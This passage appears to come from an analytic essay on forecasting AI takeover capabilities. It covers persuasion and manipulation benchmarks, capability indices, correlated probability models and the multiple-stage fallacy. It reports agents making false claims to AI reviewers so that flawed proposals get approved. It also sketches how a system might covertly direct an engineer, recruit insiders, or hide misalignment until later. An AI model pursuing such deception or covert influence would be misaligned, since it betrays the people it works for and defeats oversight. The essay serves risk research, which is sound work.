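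| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
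| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false statement | Manipulation | −0.57 |

Scores on all five tests of rational persuasion rise with general ability, although with only fifteen models a correlation of 0.50 could be due to chance. Scores on these tests correlate fairly well with one another, at 0.56 on average. Scores on the three manipulation tests are almost uncorrelated with one another (0.03), and only those on MakeMeSay rise with general ability.

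In the table, more capable models tend to score higher on honest argument but not on manipulation. This may be partly because some of the most capable models refused to manipulate, and the researchers counted a refusal as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. But it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every round of MakeMePay, so its low scores reflect propensity at least as much as ability.

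Leaving out these refusals raised the average agreement between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Models also refused in less obvious ways. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined outright, but in 64% of its answers it corrected the false statement it was supposed to defend. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the answers that argued for the falsehood, Sol convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The models' ranking on False Claim then broadly matched their general ability, and the test's average agreement with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

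The new ranking has its own bias. Models may be more likely to defend falsehoods that sound plausible, which are also easier to defend, so a model that usually declines could look more persuasive than it is. Still, the change is large, which suggests that safety training is hiding an ability the models have. That training would offer little reassurance if a system had its own goals or if people had removed the training. Developers can measure the ability more cleanly by testing a model before its final safety training.

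Even with refusals removed, a correlation of 0.34 is low. The remaining disagreement could come from disguised refusals in the other tests, which the researchers didn't count, or from real differences between the skills. The tests' rankings of the ten smaller models had an average correlation of 0.35, but their rankings of the five leading models, which matter most, had an average correlation of zero. Much of the apparent link between persuasion and general ability may therefore come from weak models that do badly at everything.

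### Agents that persuade other agents

An AI system trying to gain power might have to influence other AI systems as well as people, since organisations increasingly use AI agents to check work and make routine decisions. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, told one agent to influence another in five simulated workplaces. In three, the second agent reviewed a flawed proposal that it should have rejected. In the fourth, the agents negotiated a meeting time, and in the fifth, they worked together on a research project.

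Telling an agent to persuade the reviewer raised the approval rate by about 19 percentage points. Permission to deceive raised it by 31, and instructions to use threats by only 6. Most of the effect of persuasion appeared after the reviewer's first reply, partly because persuading agents could keep arguing after a rejection, while agents in the comparison group had to accept the first decision. The effect also doesn't reflect honest persuasion alone, because 57% of the persuading agents' conversations with reviewers contained a false claim, even though their instructions forbade this.

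No model was the best persuader overall. GPT-5.4 won approval in 31% of its attempts to persuade a reviewer, about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15%). The order reversed in the research project, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its partner's likelihood of changing direction by 47 to 62 points, depending on the partner, and GPT-5.4 raised it by at most 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to try to persuade the reviewer 13% of the time, which is too rarely to explain the reversal. Both models are quite capable, and a general index that ranked either one first would have been wrong about one of the tasks.

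That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much general ability contributes. After allowing for differences between scenarios and pairs of models, Smith and colleagues found that the instruction to persuade explained about 7% of the variation in reviewers' decisions. That figure covers only the instruction, and general ability could explain a larger or smaller share.

Persuasion can fail when an agent pushes too hard, as happened in the meeting negotiations. Persuading agents got their preferred time in 36% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents that negotiated normally. But 35% of their negotiations ended with no meeting, often because they turned down a reasonable compromise, and on average they gained nothing. A system that has to keep someone's cooperation for months would need to stop pushing at the right point, and a test that ends with a single yes or no can't measure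 whether it does.

### What a takeover would need

Persuasion could help an AI system take power in two ways. The system could slightly shift the opinions of millions of people, enough to win an election or block a law, or it could spend months directing a few well-placed people, such as a data-centre engineer. The experiments described here measure something close to the first, but none measures the second.

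| What the system needs | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| To shift public opinion | Opinions after one text conversation | People who weren't paid to take part |
| To obtain money | Donations from a £1 bonus | Anything serious to lose |
| To get a harmful proposal approved | Decisions by simulated AI reviewers | Real organisations with several checks |
| To direct a particular person for months | None of these experiments | Repeated contact, secrecy and personal risk |

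Even for public opinion, the effects fade. In the contest with expert humans, when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if a system reached enough people. But participants were paid to spend about 14 minutes in a serious conversation, and most voters wouldn't do that voluntarily.

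These results come close to the threshold in the illustrative forecasting question for persuasion, which asked whether conversations with AI would change opinions, measured a month later, at least twice as much as conversations with experienced campaigners. Immediately after the conversation, the AI models' effect was about 1.9 times the canvassers'. Months later, the ratio for all human persuaders combined was nearly five, but the human effect was almost zero by then, so even a tiny lead could produce an enormous ratio. A better question would require the AI system to beat the campaigners by a fixed margin, such as 5 points, after a month.

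Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were sometimes unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So a model's score on changing opinions is a weak guide to what it can get people to do, especially when acting could lose them their job or send them to prison.

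An average persuasion effect doesn't measure whether a system can recruit the few people it most needs. Suppose a system approaches 1,000 employees, each with a 0.5% chance of agreeing to help. It has a better than 99% chance of recruiting at least one, but if 1% of those who refuse report the approach, the company gets about ten reports. If the system instead needs the only engineer with the necessary access, its chance of success is 0.5%. In either case, the average opinion of the workforce might barely change.

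AI systems could be good at sustained influence. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, argues that they have unlimited social stamina. They don't get tired or impatient, and they can contact someone as often as is useful. Repeated conversations might also make up for the fading of earlier effects. If a monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total just after a conversation would rise from 10 to 14 and then level off at nearly 17. More frequent conversations could raise it further. But people might equally grow bored or suspicious, or mention the conversations to a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

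Sustained influence also requires much more long-horizon planning and world-model maintenance than a short conversation does. To direct an engineer for six months, a system would have to remember what it had told her, notice when she began to have doubts, and decide which small favour to ask for before the large one. A system without these abilities would probably lose her trust through the same gradual confusion that ruined the simulated vending businesses.

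Forecasters should therefore give separate dates for short persuasion and sustained influence. AI systems already beat expert humans at short persuasion, at least in text. The date for sustained influence should depend mainly on progress in planning and keeping track of people, and should hardly change if AI systems move people a few more points on an opinion scale.

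## Whether separate forecasts do better than one general index

Forecasting four abilities takes more work than forecasting one, and it can make the result worse. Someone who forecasts persuasion and planning separately can use evidence specific to each, but also has more chances to be wrong. The alternative is to follow one index of general ability and infer each specific ability from it. Researchers have tried both approaches on AI, though rarely on the same question. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have also studied when splitting an estimate into parts helps.

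### A year of separate forecasts

In a survey run between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress by the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions concerned dangerous capabilities. At the time, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and these questions asked whether each rating would rise.

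| Area | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

Model autonomy, which included the ability to avoid being shut down, overlaps with long-horizon planning.

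One way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so that lower scores are better. The three forecasts with an outcome score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who ignored the differences between the areas and gave all three 80%, because AI was improving quickly at everything, would have scored 0.04. Three questions that all resolved yes can't show that this is the better method. But participants' forecast on weapons was low for a specific reason, which was that many doubted models could devise truly novel threats. They were probably right, but this misled them because the rating could also rise if models gave novices meaningful help, and the rating did rise.

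The survey's benchmark questions give more support to separate forecasts. Participants expected a best score of 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but the actual best was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, they expected 88% and the actual best was 81%. More optimism about AI in general would have reduced the first error but increased the second.

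The persuasion question has no outcome because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under this framework in April 2025. AI Digest expected the weapons question to have no outcome for the same reason, but Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original wording. A forecast about a particular ability may therefore become impossible to check if one company changes its policy, a risk that a general index doesn't share.

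### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so a simple average would favor models tested on easier ones. To compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, the index uses the scores of a third model that was tested on benchmarks from both sets.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

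1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* controls how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a full unit above it scores 88%.

A computer adjusts every *C*, *D* and *a* until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

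### Predicting time horizons from the index

To see whether the index could predict METR's time horizons, the researchers fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They fitted the line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest. The index had an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A few benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but on far fewer models.

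SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so predictions based on it were worse than guessing the average for every model. This is surprising, since both SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks involve software. The small number of models may partly explain the result, but a test that seems close to the ability being forecast isn't necessarily a better predictor than a general index.

The fitted line gives a time horizon, in minutes, of exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the model's ability. GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65, which implies a time horizon of about three hours, but METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

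Some of the index's success just reflects progress over time, as with the correlations between benchmarks. Predicting the time horizons of the latest models is harder. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used the index in December 2025 to predict time horizons of 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's figure for GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, gives about five hours for Opus 4.5. The predictions were too low by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

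That is about as accurate as anyone could expect, since METR (2026) estimates that its own measurements could be off by a factor of roughly two in either direction. Specialists don't obviously do better. The METR researcher made forecasts for software engineering on January 14, 2026, and by the following month found them much too conservative.

For the strongest models, an index may even give an estimate when direct measurement fails. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applied the same method to Anthropic's own version of the index and predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR couldn't confirm this with the tasks it had at the time, because the longest took 30 hours and very few took more than 16.

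The index can also help with the illustrative question about long-horizon planning, which asks whether any model will have a time horizon of 1,000 hours by the end of 2028. By the formula, that requires an ability of about 4.22. The best models' ability was growing by 0.55 units a year, and continuing that trend from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a date of around June 2028. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone widens this to between December 2027 and February 2029. Extrapolating from METR's November 2026 figures, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, also gives June 2028. The two estimates could easily both be wrong, because both assume that past growth continues far beyond the range of existing tests. The same trend in the index implied a horizon of about 40 hours by November 2026, about 50% longer than METR found.

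### Abilities that follow the index at a distance

With a perfect index of general ability, a forecaster would still need to know how far each ability lags behind the others. METR applied its method to other kinds of work and found similar growth rates but very different levels. Time horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, visual computer use would take about 21 months to reach the current software level from 40 times behind, and about 27 months from 100 times behind. A forecaster who used the index to predict when software and visual computer use would each reach a given level would therefore be about two years too early for one of them, although both improve at the same pace.

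Nobody has measured the equivalent gap for sustained influence over a person or for keeping track of a changing political situation. The gap can't be calculated from the index because it is specific to those abilities.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field. For example, the small Llama model became as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies, but its general score would not have changed.

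Epoch AI has partly dealt with this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general one leaves out. Epoch AI could build a similar index for persuasion, but it would need scores for many models on the same persuasion tests, and results would have to be much more consistent across tests than they are now.

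### Rating tasks by what they demand

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) describes a model with 18 numbers, where the index uses one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first wrote a scale from 0 to 5 or more for each of 18 demands that a task can make, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and understanding what other people think. A language model then rated 16,108 questions on every scale. For example, a question about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out might be rated 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

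A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose other demands were no higher than the one they were measuring, so that those demands wouldn't distort the estimate. A model with level 5 reasoning and level 2 social understanding should solve a hard logic puzzle and mishandle a delicate negotiation, but a single index would give it one middling score.

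The researchers then trained a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The table compares its AUROC, averaged over 15 models, with that of two programs that used the question's text. AUROC here is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong.

| Basis for the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
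|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Predictions from the demand ratings scored 0.75 on entire benchmarks that the program hadn't seen. Predictions from a model's average score would get 0.5, no better than chance, because that average is the same for every question.

The ADeLe Team argues that any single dimension has limited predictive power, and criticises both Epoch's index and METR's time horizons for this reason. Its results don't settle whether separate forecasts do better, because its experiments compared demand ratings with other ways of reading a question and didn't include a version of Epoch's index. The two reported scores aren't comparable either, since the index's R² of 0.85 measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones, while ADeLe's AUROC of 0.81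 measures how well it separates the tasks a particular model can do from those it can't. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set, so a few well-chosen dimensions may capture most of the benefit.

ADeLe does give a good reason to forecast some abilities separately. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved their scores for logic and, more surprisingly, for understanding other minds. A forecaster who followed only a single index would have missed that a change in training methods improved some abilities more than others.

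But ADeLe can't yet forecast the four abilities. Only about 300 of its questions made real demands on social understanding, and few of them involved acting over time. The most advanced of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now very old. ADeLe also predicts only what an existing model can do. To predict when a future model will reach a given level, researchers would have to measure how the profiles change over several generations of models.

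### When splitting an estimate helps

Psychologists have tested the basic idea on much simpler questions. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the factor by which typical estimates missed the true value.

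| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved estimates of five of the six very large numbers, which people find hard to imagine, but worsened estimates of three of the four smaller numbers. The immigration estimate went badly wrong because people were as uncertain about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts only added uncertainty.

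MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting works best when the whole is hard to estimate, each part is easier, and the errors in the parts don't go in the same direction. The capability premise clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the ability. Forecasters can predict time horizons from years of measurements, but they have hardly any data on how well AI systems keep track of a changing world.

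The third condition is the most worrying. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with four such parts it is more than twice the correct value. Forecasters' errors about AI tend to go the same way. In a large tournament on existential risk, participants forecast scores on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had assigned probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred. Experts gave higher probabilities, but they also underestimated progress on all three. Someone who underestimates AI progress in general will probably underestimate it for all four abilities, and splitting the premise won't correct that.

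These experiments involved quantities. Splitting a probability also changes how likely the event seems. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people usually judge an event more likely when the question lists the ways it could happen. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same. Listing the ways an event could fail to happen makes it seem less likely.

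Splitting the capability premise could therefore shift a forecast in either direction, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The premise will probably seem more likely if she reads that AI systems might gain power through hacking, persuasion, trade or new technology. It will probably seem less likely if she reads that it requires a system to have all of self-location, long-horizon planning, world-model maintenance and persuasion, because she then has four ways it could fail in mind.

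The effect doesn't always appear. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives add up to less than 100%. So a forecaster can't correct for the wording by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, but she can at least write down a probability for the whole premise before splitting it. If the split version gives a very different answer, she should look for evidence that explains the change, and distrust the change if she can't find any.

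### Which abilities need their own forecast now

A separate forecast is worth making if researchers can measure the ability repeatedly and the results contain information that a general index lacks. The case is strongest for persuasion, because special training can raise it without raising general ability, and experiments on people can detect the change. Forecasters should measure it with a repeated experiment of fixed design, so that the question can still be resolved if a company stops publishing a rating. The forecast for sustained influence should cover a very wide range of dates until somebody runs a long experiment.

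METR measures long-horizon planning separately, but for software the general index predicts METR's results almost as accurately as METR can measure them. A forecaster can combine the two, using the index for new models that METR hasn't tested. The case for a separate forecast is much stronger for messy projects and for choosing a strategy, where current models do much worse than on well-defined tasks.

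For self-location, the general index is a reasonable starting point only for forecasting how well models recognise tests, and forecasters should revise that estimate when a developer changes its training methods. They can't make a fully separate forecast until they have format-controlled results from several generations of leading models.

It is too early to forecast a separate date for world-model maintenance, the ability to keep an up-to-date picture of the world. There is no standard test or series of past results for it, so a forecaster would be guessing, and her guess would mostly repeat her view of AI progress in general. Until such a test exists, it is better to forecast success at long tasks in changing conditions, such as running a business for a year, which require both planning and world-model maintenance.

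## How dependence between the abilities changes the risk estimate

After assigning a probability to each ability, a forecaster still has to combine these into a probability for the capability premise. The result depends on how many of the abilities a dangerous system needs and how likely they are to arrive together, so the same four forecasts can give the premise a probability of 13% or 97%.

### Four abilities at 60% each

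Suppose a forecaster thinks a dangerous system needs all four abilities, and gives each a 60% chance of reaching its threshold by a certain date. The chance of getting all four by then is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, if the abilities are independent, and 60% if they always arrive together. Most people would expect a figure in between, and estimating it requires a model of how the abilities depend on each other.

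A common choice is the one-factor normal model. It gives each ability a progress score made of two parts:

score = √ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ) × *E*.

*Z* is progress that all four abilities share, for example because investment in AI keeps growing. *E* is progress specific to one ability, such as a better way to train models to persuade. Each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two abilities' scores. An ability reaches its threshold by the date if its score is above −0.253, which has a 60% probability.

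Once *Z* is fixed, the abilities are independent, so the chance of all four is the chance of one raised to the fourth power. These are the figures for a correlation of 0.5:

| Shared progress | Chance for each ability | Chance of all four |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 26% | 0.5% |
| Average | 64% | 17% |
| One standard deviation above average | 91% | 69% |

The overall probability is the average over every possible value of *Z*, with likelier values counting for more. In symbols, it is the average of

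Φ((0.253 + √ρ × *Z*) / √(1 − ρ))⁴,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. For a correlation of 0.5 this comes to 29%, and for 0.8 it comes to 41%.

The same result can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities, like the premises in Carlsmith's argument.

| Correlation | First ability | Second, given the first | Third, given the first two | Fourth, given the other three | All four |
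|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 73% | 80% | 84% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 83% | 90% | 92% | 41% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The probabilities rise along each of the middle rows because every ability that arrives is evidence of fast shared progress. A forecaster can work out the correlation her beliefs imply by asking how likely planning would be to reach its threshold by the date if she learned that persuasion had done so. If her answer rises from 60% to about 73%, her correlation is about 0.5, and if it rises to about 83%, about 0.8.

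This is safer than guessing a correlation directly, because ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores, and the yes-or-no outcomes are less closely correlated. When ρ is 0.5, the outcomes have a correlation of only about 0.33. For the outcomes to have a correlation of 0.5, ρ has to be about 0.7.

### Correlated scores and correlated forecasts

Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks can't simply be used as ρ, because it describes differences between models. The calculation needs the correlation between a forecaster's uncertainties about future events. For example, ρ should reflect whether she thinks persuasion will probably be late too if planning arrives later than she expects.

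Scores for two abilities can be perfectly correlated even when the dates at which the abilities become dangerous are independent. Suppose models' planning and persuasion scores rise in perfect step at a known rate, and the only uncertainty is how high each score has to be before the ability is dangerous. If the uncertainties about the two thresholds are independent, so are the dates at which the scores reach them.

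Two abilities can also have negatively correlated scores across models but positively correlated arrival dates. If half of all developers specialised in planning and the other half in persuasion, models good at one would tend to be bad at the other. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would still delay both abilities.

A better way to estimate ρ is to separate the doubts that affect every ability from those that affect only one. If shared doubts would move an arrival date by a typical amount *S*, and specific doubts by a typical amount *D*, then

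ρ = *S*² / (*S*² + *D*²).

If both are three years, the correlation is 0.5. If shared doubts are worth four years and specific doubts two, it is 0.8.

Some doubts apply to all the abilities, such as whether investment continues, whether governments restrict large training runs, and whether current methods keep working. Others are specific to one ability, such as where its threshold lies and whether anyone trains for it. The correlation is probably higher for a distant date such as 2070, because small errors about the general pace of progress add up over decades. For a date two years away, the pace is easier to judge, and where the thresholds lie matters more. Forecasters in the existential-risk tournament underestimated progress on all three benchmarks they were asked about, which also suggests that uncertainties about different abilities are positively correlated.

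The model also assumes that every pair of abilities is equally correlated, which is unlikely. If long-horizon planning in a changing world can't reach a dangerous level without good world-model maintenance, the 60% estimate for planning already accounts for the chance that maintenance develops. Multiplying by a separate 60% for maintenance would count the same uncertainty twice. With the other abilities still independent, the chance of all four would be 0.6³, or 22%, instead of 13%.

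### When a system can do without some abilities

If any one of the four abilities is enough, correlation instead lowers the premise's probability. The premise then fails only if all four are missing. With independent abilities the chance of that is 0.4⁴, or under 3%, so the premise has a probability of 97%. Correlated abilities are more likely to be missing together, so the probability falls to about 87% at a correlation of 0.5 and 77% at 0.8.

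A single ability might be enough if people supplied the others, but a system acting alone would probably need most of them. Persuasion is the easiest of the four to replace, since a system that was good at hacking could steal what it couldn't persuade people to give it. The middle column of the table therefore adds hacking, also at 60%, and requires either hacking or persuasion along with the other three abilities.

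| Correlation | All four needed | Persuasion or hacking, plus the other three | Any one of the four is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 18% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 44% | 77% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Allowing hacking to substitute for persuasion adds about five percentage points to the risk estimate when the abilities are independent but less than three at a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, AI systems that can't persuade people probably can't hack either, so the substitute is often missing when a system would need it.

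Unless the abilities are very highly correlated, deciding how many of the four a dangerous system needs matters more than estimating the correlation precisely. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability is three times as high if any one ability is enough as it is if all four are needed. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 changes each of these probabilities by at most about 12 percentage points.

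### The effect on Carlsmith's total

Carlsmith's credences for his last five premises multiply to 7.9%. The table shows the result of multiplying this by the probability of each version of the capability premise. Carlsmith's own 65% for that premise gives 5.1%.

| Correlation | Total if all four are needed | Total if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 6.1% |
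| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

These totals are wrong because they assume the later premises keep the same probabilities. Each of those probabilities is conditional on the capability premise, so redefining that premise changes what the forecaster assumes when she estimates them.

If the premise requires all four abilities, it describes more dangerous systems than Carlsmith had in mind, because they can recognise tests, recover from mistakes and win people over. Power-seeking by such systems should be more likely to grow until humanity loses control, so his 40% for disempowerment should rise. As an extreme case, suppose that only systems with all four abilities could cause a catastrophe, and that his total of 5.1% is correct. Cutting the capability premise from 65% to 29% would then have to raise the product of the other five probabilities from 7.9% to about 17.5%, leaving the total unchanged. If the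 premise requires only one of the abilities, it includes much weaker systems, such as one that is very persuasive but can't plan far ahead, and the later probabilities should fall.

The speed of progress also links the premises. If all four abilities arrive by an early date, AI has probably progressed quickly, and Carlsmith points out that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who gives a far higher probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith, said he would be much more optimistic if AGI came after 2070. For Soares, at least, meeting the capability premise early is evidence for the later premises.

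The totals in the table therefore show how sensitive the chain is to its first number, but they are not new estimates of the risk. Anyone who splits the capability premise has to reconsider the later premises.

### How far apart the abilities arrive

Dependence also affects how long the world would have some of the abilities but not others. Suppose the arrival date of each of the four abilities follows a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of three years. If the dates are independent, the first ability arrives on average about three years before the mean and the last about three years after it, a gap of about six years.

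| Correlation | First ability, before the average date | Last ability, after the average date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 years | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these figures scale with the standard deviation. If it were one year, the gap between independent abilities would be about two years.

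Forecasters can easily overlook the delay between each ability being likely and all four being likely. If the abilities are independent, each is 60% likely to have arrived about nine months after the average date, but the chance of having all four doesn't reach 60% until 2.8 years later.

If one ability is clearly behind the others, the date when all four exist depends almost entirely on it. For example, if world-model maintenance has an average date five years later than the other three, and the dates are again independent, the full set is complete on average only about seven months after maintenance's own average date. Better forecasts of the three leading abilities would hardly improve the estimate, so a forecaster should spend most of her effort on the slowest one.

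News about one ability should also change the forecast dates for the others, unless the forecaster treats the abilities as independent. If persuasion arrived three years earlier than expected, a forecaster who assumes a correlation of 0.5 between arrival dates should move the other dates about a year and a half earlier. With a correlation of 0.8, she should move them 2.4 years earlier.

A long gap could give people useful warnings, because systems with only some of the abilities might try to gain power and fail. Carlsmith expects a good number of these "warning shots" before anything truly large-scale, and this is one of his main reasons for doubting that power-seeking will do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He imagines AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people responding with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents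 led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, which may have harmed them.

Soares expects few such warnings. He thinks only a very narrow range of capabilities would let a system do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, and that progress could pass through that range "in a weekend". He also doubts that people would learn from a warning. He predicted that the world wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19 cost around ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but thought a vivid enough disaster would be different. If an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds but thought it very unlikely, because the range of capabilities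 is so narrow.

They disagree about how narrow Soares's range is partly because they disagree about how strongly the abilities are correlated. The range is narrow if the abilities improve together, because a system able to do great damage can then soon do anything else it needs. If the abilities arrive years apart, the range is wider, and partly capable systems have more time to fail in public.

The order in which the abilities arrive matters as much as the length of the gap between them. If self-location arrives last, misaligned systems will keep revealing their misalignment in tests, and people will have plenty of evidence. If it arrives first, systems may hide their intentions while the other abilities develop. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term objectives might behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. People would learn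 much less from six years of such good behavior than from two years of visible failures.

If any one ability is enough, the danger begins when the first one arrives, so the gap gives no advance warning. In the independent case, that is about three years before the average date. The danger grows as the other abilities arrive.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Writers on AI risk have long argued about whether breaking an event into steps makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the problem its usual name in March 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which takes its main example from American politics.

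In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in 2015, but he objects to the method because it didn't count passing the first four stages as evidence that Trump would pass the rest.

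In the one-factor model, with six stages at 50% each and a correlation of 0.5, the chance of passing all six is one in seven, or 14%. Even this moderate dependence makes the chance about nine times what it would be if the stages were independent. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 71% chance of passing the other two, which is close to the markets' estimate. That doesn't prove 0.5 was the right correlation, since the markets had seven months of extra news.

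Yudkowsky describes three errors, and a forecaster who splits the capability premise can make all of them.

| Error | How it could happen with the four abilities |
|---|---|
| Multiplying probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages happened | Giving every ability 60%, when the later ones should be 73%, 80% and 84% |
| Ignoring other ways to reach the result | Treating persuasion as essential, when hacking could replace it |
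| Giving every stage a middling probability | Dividing planning into five skills and giving each 80%, which makes planning only 33% likely |

People make the first error even when they know about it. Yudkowsky says that imagining Trump winning four stages changes people's minds much less than seeing him win them. Similarly, a forecaster who imagines an AI system running a six-month project will probably revise her other beliefs less than if she had watched one do it.

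The third error is especially tempting for careful people because they have learned to distrust confident predictions. The market prices implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and, if he did, about an 80% chance that he would win the convention. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market behind them.

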